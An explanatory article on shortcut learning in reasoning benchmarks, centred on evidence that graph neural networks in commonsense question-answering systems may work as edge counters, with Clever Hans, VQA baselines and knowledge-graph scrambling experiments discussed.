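# Shortcut learning in reasoning benchmarks: when complex models solve question-answering datasets by counting

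## What a benchmark score is taken to show, and how it can mislead

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models. Many benchmarks are named after an ability, such as reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning, and people tend to take a high score as evidence that the model has that ability. This inference can fail because of shortcut learning, in which a model gets the questions right by learning a rule that doesn't require the ability. In some reasoning benchmarks, the rule is little more than a count. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have found such rules in benchmarks about text, pictures and collections of facts, but they still disagree about how much the findings prove about the models.

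### How a benchmark produces a score

A question-answering benchmark pairs each question with a stored correct answer. Some benchmarks offer a list of options, while others require the model to write a word or a number. The usual measure is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) describe a benchmark as a dataset and a measure of performance that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods.

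Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, add another element, the abstract ability that the questions and the measure stand for. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, that ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. But the scoring only checks whether the final answer matches the stored one, so a model that guesses the right answer earns the same point as one that works it out.

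Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence for it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested benchmark labels by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured different things, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Part of the reason may be that a better model tends to be better at everything, which Desai and colleagues did not correct for. Even so, the word "reasoning" in a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what information its score adds.

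### What a score needs beside it

An accuracy of 64% can be impressive or worthless, depending on how well the simplest methods score. Random guessing gives the chance level, which is 20% with five options and 50% with two. Always giving the most frequent answer beats chance when some answers are correct more often than others. Researchers also run simple baselines, which are deliberately plain methods, to measure how much of a benchmark can be solved without anything more complex.

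VQA, a benchmark of free-form questions about photographs, is a good case because its makers published a whole ladder of such methods. *VQA* (2015) gives these accuracies for all questions and for the questions whose answer is a number:

| Method | All questions | Number questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 29.66% | 0.39% |
| Most frequent answer for each question type | 37.54% | 35.77% |
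| Words of the question, no picture | 48.09% | 36.70% |
| Best model, question and picture | 57.75% | 36.77% |

The best model's score of 57.75% suggests a moderate ability to understand pictures only when it is read alone. Without the picture, the method in the row above scores about ten points lower, and a version of the best model that reads the question with the same kind of network scores about seven points lower (50.39%). On number questions, the picture adds almost nothing. The best model beats a method that has never seen a photograph by 0.07 points, and a fixed answer for each question type by exactly one point. People who saw the photographs scored about 83% both overall and on number questions, so most of the questions could be answered from the photographs.

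Scores also depend partly on chance. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three points, so a one-point lead over another model may be noise. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Shortcuts and statistical features

Suppose a quiz has 100 questions about photographs, and 50 of them begin with "how many". The quiz writers liked pictures of pairs, so the answer to 35 of those 50 is 2. A program that prints 2 whenever a question begins with "how many" gets 70% of those questions right without opening a photograph.

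The opening words are a statistical feature, meaning a simple measurement of the question that correlates with its correct answer. The rule "if it begins with 'how many', answer 2" is a shortcut because it gets benchmark questions right without the ability the benchmark was meant to test, which here is counting things in a picture. Features in real benchmarks are often less obvious, such as the number of stored facts that link a question to an answer or the number of rules in a logic problem. The answer 2 does turn up again in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos.

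A shortcut differs from a memorised answer key because the program has stored no answers and would do just as well on another 50 "how many" questions by the same writers. Shortcuts are therefore hard to catch by ordinary testing.

### Clever Hans

The standard warning comes from animal psychology. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, believed he had taught his horse Hans to calculate, spell and read a calendar. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Oskar Pfungst then reported controlled experiments in *Clever Hans* (1907).

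In one of Pfungst's tests, Hans had to tap the number on a card. He was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 when nobody present could see the card. When Hans wore large blinders, he was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he managed to see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners were unknowingly giving cues. They leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up by a tiny amount when the taps reached the number they expected. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got the answer 14.

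This last experiment is the most informative because it set the cue against the right answer, and Hans followed the cue. Researchers who study benchmarks do much the same when they hide part of a question or rewrite it so that the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. Hans's most frequent answer was 3, which he tended to tap under all sorts of conditions, so Pfungst gave little weight to a correct 3. More trials of the usual kind, in which Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer, would not have revealed that he was relying on cues.

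### Testing inside and outside the distribution

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in general terms. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Many rules can fit the same examples. Some fail on any new example. Others, called shortcuts, work on new examples of the same kind but fail when something changes that should make no difference. The intended rule works on new examples with or without such a change.

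Geirhos and colleagues ran a toy experiment with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. All three rules work on new pictures with the same layout, and the network did very well on those. When the layout was changed so that position no longer predicted shape, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position.

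A test is in-distribution if the same process produces the training and test questions, as with new pictures in the old layout, and out-of-distribution if different processes produce them, as with pictures in a changed layout. Most benchmarks test in-distribution. Their makers shuffle one pool of questions and split it, so any quirk of the pool appears in both the training and test sets. In the invented quiz, "how many" would predict the answer 2 in both sets, but not in a quiz by writers who didn't favor pairs.

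A drop in accuracy on out-of-distribution questions does not always reveal a shortcut, since the new questions may be harder. Geirhos and colleagues ask that such tests have a well-defined intended solution, which helps. They also favour tests that most current models struggle with. These are useful challenges, but a collection of tests chosen for their difficulty cannot show how common the failures are.

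Geirhos and colleagues propose not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score just as well. This rule only assigns the burden of proof; they hold that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities.

### Language models, knowledge graphs and graph neural networks

Some of the clearest evidence on counting comes from systems that answer commonsense questions with the help of stored facts. These systems are commonly tested on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark with five options per question. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point to an item that asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. The association between the words is enough to find the answer, "populated areas". Nwadike and colleagues argue more broadly that final-answer accuracy is an insufficient measure of reasoning. One easy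 item proves little about a whole benchmark, though, so the extent of the problem has to be measured.

A typical system of this kind includes a pretrained language model and a knowledge graph. The language model is a neural network that engineers first train on a large amount of text to predict missing or next words, and then usually train further on the benchmark's own questions. The knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links, or edges, between concepts, or nodes. For example, an edge labelled "at location" might run from "child" to "classroom". For each answer option, a program collects the edges that connect the concepts in the question with those in the option.

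A graph neural network then processes this small graph. Each node starts with a list of numbers and combines it with the lists of its neighbours. After one round a node holds information about its direct neighbours, and after two rounds about nodes two edges away. Designers therefore describe the process as reasoning along chains of facts. This is the claimed mechanism, the process they say produces the model's gain in accuracy. But the output may depend mostly on how many edges of each type the graph contains. The Graph Soft Counter, a 2021 model that adds up one learned number per edge type, uses only these counts.

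### Three claims that people run together

Critics of a benchmark result may mean that the dataset permits a shortcut, that a given model uses it, or that a model outperforms its predecessor for some reason other than the claimed mechanism. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often mistake proof of one for proof of another.

It is easiest to show that a dataset permits a shortcut, because a high score from one simple method is enough. SNLI is a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the hypotheses alone. It got 70% right, while guessing would get about a third. The same kind of model got 91% when given both sentences.

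A model given both sentences may still use the premise, even if a model given only the hypothesis can answer correctly. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a simple or premise-blind model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label. The full model gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% when the label changed from "neither" to "supports". The average is about 73%, well above what a pure shortcut could reach and well below the original 91%, so their paper's title somewhat overstates its results. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on full inputs may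 still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

A model's wrong answers can also suggest that it relies on a shortcut. In the first version of VQA, 2 was the answer to 31% of "how many" questions. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that when models got such questions wrong, they very often answered 2, 1 or 3, the most frequent answers in training. This is consistent with a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence than testing the model on an edited question, because a model that counts but is off by one in photographs with few objects would make similar mistakes.

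Researchers can also credit a higher score to the wrong cause, even when no shortcut is involved. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of improvements in language modelling that researchers had credited to new network designs. The improvements came instead from better tuning of the training settings, and with equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

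The usual check is an ablation, in which researchers remove or disable one part of a model or its input and measure how much the score drops. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend ablations but warn that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. If accuracy falls when the graph neural network is removed, the network contributed something, but its contribution could be a count. Replacing the network with a counter tests this more directly than removing it.

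The same dispute now surrounds reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined the internal activity of small language models before and after this training and concluded that they had become better at exploiting what the input already contains rather than at reasoning beyond it.

The main kinds of study bear on the three claims as follows:

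| What researchers do | What the result bears on |
|---|---|
| Hide the passage, the question or the image | Whether the dataset permits a shortcut |
| Fit simple predictors to counts and frequencies | Whether the dataset permits a shortcut |
| Train a model on artificial logic problems with a known statistical feature | Whether the model uses the shortcut |
| Change the test questions so that the shortcut fails | Whether the model uses the shortcut |
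| Audit the solutions that a model writes out | Whether the model uses the shortcut |
| Scramble the knowledge graph | Whether the gain comes from the claimed mechanism |
| Replace a complex part with a counter | Whether the gain comes from the claimed mechanism, and whether the dataset permits a shortcut |

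## Replacing a graph reasoning network with a counter

In *GNN Is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took question-answering systems that combine a language model with a graph neural network (GNN) and replaced the GNN with a module that adds up edges. Accuracy was one to four points higher than with the best GNN in the comparison, depending on the benchmark and the language model. The result casts doubt on the claim that these networks work by reasoning along chains of facts.

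### The facts and the questions

The facts come from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday concepts with entries such as "gambler, capable of, lose money". *Align, Mask and Select* (2019) gives its size as more than 8 million nodes and 21 million edges, but the systems described here use an extract of about 800,000 nodes and 2.5 million edges. They also simplify the relations (the edge labels). For example, *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (2021) selects 31 of ConceptNet's 47 relation types and merges them into 17. Wang and colleagues also use 17.

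Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built *CommonsenseQA* from the same graph, including most of the wrong answers. They took one concept, such as "river", and three others that ConceptNet links to it by the same relation, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", which are all linked to "river" by location. A paid worker wrote three questions about the river, each with a different one of these three concepts as its only correct answer. One asks where on a river a person could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the answer is "waterfall". The worker then added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet with the same relation to "river" and one made up. ConceptNet therefore links four of the five options to the question's main concept by the same relation. The made-up option, which is always wrong, may have no such link, and a program that counts links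 could detect the difference.

This procedure produced 12,247 questions, though the version used since then has 12,102. On the original version, the best model that Talmor and colleagues tried, the language model BERT, got 55.9% right, while people got 88.9%. Because the official test answers are secret, researchers usually compare systems on an "in-house" test set taken from the public questions.

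OpenBookQA has 5,957 questions about elementary science, with four options each. It also comes with a collection of science facts as text, and some systems give the language model the facts that match each question. The questions do not come from ConceptNet, although systems often use it to answer them.

### How a graph network joins the language model

KagNet (2019), MHGRN (2020) and QA-GNN (2021) all follow the usual design. For each answer option, a graph network processes a small piece of ConceptNet, and the system combines the result with the language model's encoding of the text to score that option. It then chooses the option with the highest score. In the main comparisons, the language model is RoBERTa.

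KagNet lists the paths between question concepts and answer concepts, reads each path as a sequence and learns how much weight to give each one. MHGRN passes information along several edges in a single step, so it can use longer paths without listing them all. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) adds a context node that represents the question and the option as a whole and has an edge to every concept they mention. The node's initial values come from the language model, which also rates how relevant each concept is to the question. The program keeps the 200 highest-rated concepts, then passes information along the edges for five rounds.

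Yasunaga and colleagues argued that this design helps with structured reasoning, by which they meant the precise handling of things like negation or a change of topic. On CommonsenseQA questions with words such as "not" or "unlikely", QA-GNN got 58.8% right, against 54.2% for RoBERTa alone and 54.8% for MHGRN. When they removed the edges between the context node and the concepts, QA-GNN's accuracy on these questions fell to 55.1%. They also edited individual questions. RoBERTa answered "hair brush" whether or not the question said that a round brush was used for hair. QA-GNN correctly switched to "art supply" when the question said the brush was not used for hair, but it failed on a double negation.

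They had two further kinds of evidence. In a pilot experiment, they trained QA-GNN on formal queries over a knowledge graph, such as one for the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. It ranked the right answer in its top three 40% of the time, against 15% for a language model without a graph network. They also traced the attention weights, which set how much each node draws on each neighbour. In one question, the strongest weights led from "elevator" and "basement" to "building" and then to the answer, "office building". In another, "sea" and "ocean" connected "crab" to "salt water", although the question did not need to mention either.

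The negation result is weaker than it looks, because QA-GNN's gain over RoBERTa on negation questions (4.6 points) is no larger than its gain on all questions (4.7). QA-GNN does stand out from MHGRN, which gained 2.4 points overall but only 0.6 on negation. The formal queries show that a network of this kind can learn to combine several conditions when its training requires it, but training on CommonsenseQA may not.

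### Which parts the networks could do without

Before building a replacement, Wang and colleagues looked for parts of the three networks that they could remove without losing accuracy. They applied sparse variational dropout, a method engineers normally use to shrink neural networks. It turns each weight, or adjustable number, into a random draw around a typical value, and the amount of randomness is learned during training. The training objective rewards correct answers, which keeps the randomness low in weights that matter, but it also rewards randomness itself. A weight that contributes nothing to the answers therefore drifts towards pure noise, and the method sets it to zero. The share of weights left in a layer roughly measures how much the network needs that layer.

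In all three networks, pruning removed almost all the weights from the layers that process the initial node embeddings, the lists of numbers that identify the concept at each node. In QA-GNN, the layer that processes the relevance ratings could also be removed, and the layers that compute attention lost many of their weights. The edge encoder, which processes the relation on each edge and the types of the nodes at its ends, kept a large share of its weights. The pruned networks scored at least as well as the originals. On the in-house test set, KagNet rose from 69.01% to 70.48%, MHGRN from 71.11% to 72.66% and QA-GNN from 73.41% to 73.57%.

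Without node embeddings, a graph network can't distinguish "river" from "elevator". Its input shows that a location edge joins some question concept to some answer concept, but doesn't identify those concepts, except through whatever the context node brings in from the language model. It is odd that a system meant to reason about facts can keep its score without this information.

QA-GNN's own ablation results do not fully match the pruning results, though. When Yasunaga and colleagues removed the relevance ratings from the attention step, accuracy on the development questions, which researchers use for tuning, fell from 76.54% to 75.56%. Removing the relations instead lowered it to 75.61%. By that measure, the two matter about equally. Pruning changes how a network trains, so a part that helps a little under ordinary training may become dispensable under pruning.

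### The Graph Soft Counter, step by step

The replacement, which Wang and colleagues named the Graph Soft Counter, keeps the edge encoder and throws away nearly everything else. For each answer option it works as follows:

1. A program builds the small graph, with a context node linked to every concept in the question and the option. It stores each edge in both directions.
2. The edge encoder gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1. It uses only the relation and the types of the two nodes (context, question concept, answer concept or other).
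3. Every node starts with the number 0. In each layer, an edge adds the number of the node it comes from to its own number. Each node then takes the sum of the numbers on its incoming edges.
4. After two layers, the number at the context node is the graph score. The system adds it to the language model's score for the same option.

The 17 merged ConceptNet relations and two kinds of context edge, each in two directions, give 38 relation labels. The node at each end of an edge has one of four types, so the encoder can produce at most 4 × 38 × 4 = 608 different weights. The encoder is in effect a table of learned weights for kinds of edge, and the layers that add these weights have no parameters to learn.

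A little algebra shows that the result is a weighted count. Write w(u→v) for the weight of the edge from node u to node v, and c for the context node. All nodes start at 0, so the first layer simply gives each node the total weight of its incoming edges:

n₁(v) = Σ w(u→v), summed over every node u with an edge to v

In the second layer, the edge from v to the context node carries its own weight plus n₁(v), and the context node adds up what arrives:

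score = Σ [w(v→c) + n₁(v)], summed over every node v linked to c

Putting the first line into the second gives:

score = Σ w(v→c) + Σ Σ w(u→v)

The single sum covers the edges that end at the context node, and the double sum covers those that end at its neighbours, which are the concepts in the question and the option. Each of these edges adds its weight to the total once, so the score is a weighted count of the edges within two steps of the context node.

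Suppose that the question has one concept and the option has one concept. Let context edges weigh 0.5 and an edge between the question concept and the answer concept weigh 0.8, in both directions. (These weights are invented for the example.) If ConceptNet links the two concepts, the totals are:

| Edges that end at | Linked option | Unlinked option |
|---|---|---|
| The context node | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
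| The question concept | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.5 |
| The answer concept | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Graph score | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The link adds 1.6 points, twice its weight, because the graph stores it in both directions. If the system converts scores to probabilities by the usual exponentiation, a 1.6-point lead multiplies the odds of the linked option by about five.

The formula also shows that the counter cannot detect whether edges form a chain. Suppose "crab" has an edge to "sea", and "sea" has an edge to "salt water". The counter adds the edge at "crab" to the edge at "salt water". It would give the same score if the two were linked by the same relations to separate outside concepts of the same type, with no chain between them. It also cannot count a link against an option, because no weight is negative.

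Edges between two question concepts hardly matter to the choice either, since they add the same amount to every option. Wang and colleagues list the 30 largest weights the counter learned and treat a high weight as a sign of importance. But the nine largest, up to 0.96 for a "desires" edge, all belong to edges between two question concepts. Among the edges that can separate one option from another, the largest weight is 0.31, for an "is" edge from an answer concept to a question concept.

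An even simpler version, the hard counter, uses whole-number counts. A program counts how often each combination of relation and node types occurs in the graph, and a small two-layer network turns these counts into a score.

### The scores

The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs where Wang and colleagues report one. In the last column, the language model also receives the science facts as text.

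| System | CommonsenseQA, in-house test | OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA with science facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 68.69 ± 0.56 | 64.80 ± 2.37 | 78.40 ± 1.64 |
| With KagNet | 69.01 ± 0.76 | – | – |
| With MHGRN | 71.11 ± 0.81 | 66.85 ± 1.19 | 80.6 |
| With QA-GNN | 73.41 ± 0.92 | 67.80 ± 2.75 | 82.77 ± 1.56 |
| With hard counter, one step | 73.62 ± 0.12 | – | – |
| With hard counter, two steps | 74.13 ± 0.08 | – | – |
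| With Graph Soft Counter | 74.48 ± 0.41 | 70.33 ± 0.81 | 86.67 ± 0.46 |

On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN adds 4.7 points to the language model's score and the soft counter adds 5.8. The counter has about 3,000 learnable parameters, against 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph network. Neither count includes the language model, which both systems need and which accounts for nearly all of QA-GNN's roughly 360 million parameters.

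The counter's lead over QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA is 1.07 points, not much more than the standard deviation of QA-GNN's runs, so it is safer to call the counter "at least as good" than "better". The gap is smaller on the official leaderboard, where the counter scores 76.2% and QA-GNN 76.1%. *Knowledge Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the counter's designers, reports 76.4% for the counter. Such models are known to be unstable, and *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* reports training every model six times and keeping the three that best fit the training questions.

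The OpenBookQA results are noisier, and the comparison depends on a correction. The QA-GNN paper originally reported 70.53% without the science facts, which would put it level with the counter. Wang and colleagues found that this figure came from choosing, for each run, the version that did best on the test questions. Choosing by the development questions, as is proper, gives 70.20%, 64.80% and 68.40% for the three runs. The average is 67.80%, which the current version of the paper reports. The counter's lead of 2.5 points is hard to interpret because QA-GNN's own runs differ by more than five points. Its lead of 3.9 points with the science facts is firmer. With those facts, according to Zhang, the counter reached 87.4% on the official OpenBookQA leaderboard, just above the 87.2% of UnifiedQA, a system about 30 times larger.

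The strongest evidence against the idea of reasoning along chains comes from varying the size of the graph. The soft counter did best when the graph held only the concepts mentioned in the question and the option, with no outside concept like "sea" to bridge them. Adding more concepts did not help, and the counter scored 74.40% on the in-house test set with up to 32 nodes and 73.89% with up to 256. The one-step hard counter already matched QA-GNN. Chains through outside concepts are therefore not needed to reach these scores, though QA-GNN may still use them. Wang and colleagues also report in their conference slides that the counter beats other graph networks on MetaQA, a benchmark that includes questions requiring several links in a knowledge graph to be followed.

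### How much the counter proves about the networks

The counter gains more than five points from the knowledge graph, so the graph's edges carry information that RoBERTa either lacked or did not use. This gain does not establish whether the facts on those edges have to be true, which researchers have tested by scrambling the graph.

Besides counting edges, both counters learn from thousands of training questions which kinds of edge favour an answer, and the hard counter's small network can also learn combinations of counts. Wang and colleagues did not report a version in which every edge counts equally, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the number of edges and how much from the learned weights. They call counting a simple kind of reasoning, which seems fair, but it is far from the kind that the attention trails in the QA-GNN paper suggest.

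It is harder to say whether QA-GNN itself counts, because two systems can reach the same accuracy by different methods. The pruning shows that a network can do without node embeddings, but such a network could compute many functions of typed edges other than a count. An unpruned network may also use the embeddings even if it doesn't need them.

Wang and colleagues compared which questions each system answered correctly. Two runs of the soft counter overlapped in 69%, which they took as a sign that the datasets are noisy. They do not say what the 69% is a percentage of. It is unlikely to be a share of one run's correct answers. Each run got about 74% of the questions right, so the overlap would be about 51% of all questions, less than the 55% that two unrelated runs with this accuracy would share by chance. If it is a share of all questions, the two runs had about 93% of their correct answers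 in common, which is close agreement and does not suggest unusual noise.

They also found that the counter shared the most correct answers with QA-GNN, fewer with MHGRN and the fewest with RoBERTa alone, and concluded that it behaves much like the other graph networks. But the systems' accuracy follows the same order, and a more accurate system tends to share more correct answers with any other system, however it works. Comparing mistakes would have been more informative, because two systems that pick the same wrong option are more likely to have used the same rule.

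Negation offers a better test. Adding "not" to a question leaves its concepts and their edges unchanged, so the counter's graph score stays the same and only the language model's score can change. In QA-GNN, the negation can also affect the graph network, through the context node. If the counter matched QA-GNN's 58.8% on negated questions, that would undercut Yasunaga and colleagues' best evidence for structured reasoning. If it fell back towards MHGRN's 54.8%, the graph network would be doing something that a counter can't. Wang and colleagues report no separate score for these questions.

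Their main conclusion, that existing graph networks "may just perform some simple reasoning such as counting", is suitably careful. Zhang makes the stronger claim that the graph network "essentially works as a counter". The results support the first statement. They show that a gain of this size on these benchmarks is no evidence of reasoning along chains, since a method that cannot follow a chain gains as much.

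### Do the wrong options explain it?

The design of CommonsenseQA's wrong options may explain why counting works. TAU NLP's official *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* includes a warning that models using ConceptNet may be able to rule out the made-up option, leaving four choices instead of five. A counter looks well suited to this because the other four options all have a link to the question's main concept.

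Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) write in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* that both of the added wrong options are unlinked in ConceptNet, which would make the flaw twice as large. But Talmor and colleagues, who built the dataset, took one of the two from ConceptNet with the same relation, and the leaderboard's warning matches their account.

A rough calculation shows that one unlinked option per question would be enough to explain the two-step hard counter's gain. RoBERTa alone gets 31.3% of the in-house test questions wrong. If its mistakes fall evenly on the four wrong options, it picks the made-up one in about 7.8% of questions. If a counter always ruled that option out, and RoBERTa's next choice were right 69% of the time, its usual accuracy, the score would rise by 5.4 points, the same as the two-step hard counter's gain.

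Other evidence counts against the idea that the soft counter picks out the made-up option by its missing link. Four relations (location, causes, capable of and antonym) produced about 82% of the questions, so if the counter worked this way, edges of these kinds between question and answer concepts should carry noticeable weight. None of them is among the 30 largest weights, so each is below 0.04, compared with 0.31 for "is". Talmor and colleagues also excluded "is a" relations when they generated the questions. However, the weights are weaker evidence because Wang and colleagues do not say which benchmark the counter was trained on when it learned them.

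A second problem is that the soft counter also gained on OpenBookQA, whose wrong options were not drawn from ConceptNet. It gained 5.5 points without the science facts and 8.3 with them. Wang and colleagues also list two other graph networks, RGCN and GconAttn, that had the same links available on CommonsenseQA but scored slightly below RoBERTa alone. An unlinked option may be a usable clue, but evidently not every network uses it.

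RoBERTa may also have done part of the filtering, since language models learn some of the same associations from text. Cui and colleagues examined BERT's 144 attention heads, the units that set how much each word draws on the others. Before any training on CommonsenseQA, the best head linked the answer most strongly to the question's main concept in 46.8% of questions, against 10.5% by chance, but the average across all heads was only 12.4%.

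The remaining words of the question are a more likely source of the counter's gain. To make one option right and the others wrong, the workers had to add details, which bring in more concepts. In the river question, the cup and the water could favour "waterfall" over "bridge" even though ConceptNet links both to "river". Talmor and colleagues anticipated this and told workers to avoid words strongly related to the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door", but weaker links may well remain. Removing the main concept's edges from the graph and rerunning the counter would show how much of the gain remains without them.

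### Where these benchmarks stand now

The counter's 76% on the official CommonsenseQA test was good for a system of its size in 2021, but language models have since scored much higher. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Commonsenseqa*, an online table of published results, lists 90.4% for Google's PaLM 2 and 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken. Both scores are above the 88.9% that Talmor and colleagues measured for people. KEAR, which retrieves ConceptNet facts and dictionary definitions and gives them to the language model as text, scores 89.4%, or 91.2% with a different language model.

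The leading entries mostly differ in their language models, so these scores do not show that later graph networks have learned to do more than count. Showing that would require scoring a graph network and a counter with the same language model on the same questions, as in the 2021 comparison.

Developers also seem to have lost interest in CommonsenseQA. LLM Stats' score-tracking page, *CommonSenseQA*, lists only Mistral NeMo, at 70.4%. A graph module could add at most eight points to the score of a language model that already gets 92% right, so the benchmark now leaves little room to distinguish a reasoning network from a counter.

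## What happens when the knowledge graph is scrambled

If a graph network gains accuracy by reasoning with facts, replacing them with false ones should remove that gain. Researchers have tested this by scrambling the knowledge graph, and the results depend on the benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, most kinds of scrambling eliminate the gain. On OpenBookQA, a system can lose almost the entire graph and keep nearly all of its gain, so that gain must have come from something else.

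### Corrupting the graph of a trained system

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained two systems with the true ConceptNet graph. They then froze the systems to prevent further learning, corrupted every edge in the graph and tested the systems again. Both systems used BERT-Base, a small version of BERT, as the language model. One added MHGRN, the graph network that handles several edges in a single step. The other added a Relation Network, which scores the paths between question and answer concepts. The researchers also trained BERT-Base without a graph for comparison.

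They used five kinds of corruption, which would affect an edge such as "child, at location, classroom" as follows:

- **Relation swapping** exchanges the labels of two randomly chosen edges, so a child might now be "capable of" a classroom.
- **Relation replacement** gives the edge the least fitting label, according to a separate model that rates how likely an edge is to exist.
- **Edge rewiring** keeps "child, at location" but attaches it to a concept that had no link to "child".
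- **Edge deletion** removes all but ten edges from the whole graph.
- **Learned replacement** also changes only labels, but a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses them. The program starts from a random concept, picks one of its edges and gives it a new label from among the least plausible ones. Its reward rises as the frozen system's answers get closer to the correct ones.

The learned corruption is thus optimized to make the graph as false as possible while keeping the system as accurate as possible. The table shows MHGRN's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Plausibility is the average rating of the edges in the CommonsenseQA experiment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

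| Graph at test time | Plausibility | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT-Base alone) | – | 53.41 | 62.00 |
| True graph | 0.940 | 57.21 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped | 0.831 | 53.42 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced | 0.329 | 52.22 | 67.60 |
| Edges rewired | 0.505 | 52.22 | 67.00 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 0.933 | 51.00 | 67.60 |
| Learned replacement | 0.314 | 55.52 | 67.70 |

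The Relation Network's results were much the same. It scored 53.42% on CommonsenseQA under three different corruptions, and MHGRN got the same score with swapped relations. Such exact agreement is odd for averages of three runs, so the small differences among the corrupted scores deserve little weight.

### CommonsenseQA: the labels matter

On CommonsenseQA, the true graph adds 3.8 points to MHGRN's score, and each of the four simple corruptions eliminates the entire gain. With the edges deleted, MHGRN scores lower than BERT-Base alone, which suggests that an unfamiliar graph can cause a frozen network to make errors beyond those caused by missing facts.

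Swapping edge labels is the most informative of the simple corruptions because it leaves every link in place. A network that only checked whether a question concept and an answer concept were linked would have performed just as well. The Graph Soft Counter gives each kind of edge its own weight, so swapped labels would probably hurt it too. MHGRN's drop in performance therefore shows that it uses the labels, but not whether it reasons with them or adds up weights.

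Learned replacement keeps 2.1 of the 3.8 points and simple replacement keeps none, although the learned graph is slightly less plausible. Raman and colleagues conclude that the systems do not use the graph as people would. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that any nonsense would work as well, because the program searched for false labels that suited the network. Two relations with different meanings may have almost the same effect on a network, in which case exchanging them would preserve the signal. The reward also depends on the correct answers, so the program could learn to put influential labels on edges that favour those answers. The optimised graph may therefore contain useful information in a form that people can't read.

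### OpenBookQA: a gain without a graph

On OpenBookQA, the graph appears to raise accuracy by six points, but deleting all but ten of its edges lowers it by only 0.4 points, or about two of the 500 test questions. Ten edges are too few to supply the facts or a useful count for the rest of the gain, so this gain does not come from counting edges at test time.

Raman and colleagues went further and replaced the graph network's entire output with zeros. MHGRN still scored 66.40% on OpenBookQA, 4.4 points above BERT-Base alone, although the same change lowered its CommonsenseQA score to 53.99%. Most of the OpenBookQA gain must therefore arise during training. Training alongside a graph network may have changed what BERT learned, or BERT-Base alone may have had less favourable settings or worse luck.

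Later results make it more likely that the comparison was uneven. *SALKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the scrambling experiments, found no such gain. Its best BERT-Base runs on OpenBookQA scored 53.60% without a graph and 53.20% with MHGRN. RoBERTa averaged 68.73% without a graph and 68.87% with MHGRN. The two studies also report scores 8.4 points apart for the same language model on the same benchmark, 62.00% in the scrambling experiments and 53.60% in *SALKG*.

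This also affects the Graph Soft Counter. Its 5.5-point gain on OpenBookQA without the science facts was measured from a RoBERTa score of 64.80%. Measured from the 68.73% that Chan and colleagues got, the gain would be 1.6 points, which would be weaker evidence that the counter does more than detect CommonsenseQA's made-up options. The counter's larger gain with the science facts was measured from a different baseline, so this comparison doesn't affect it.

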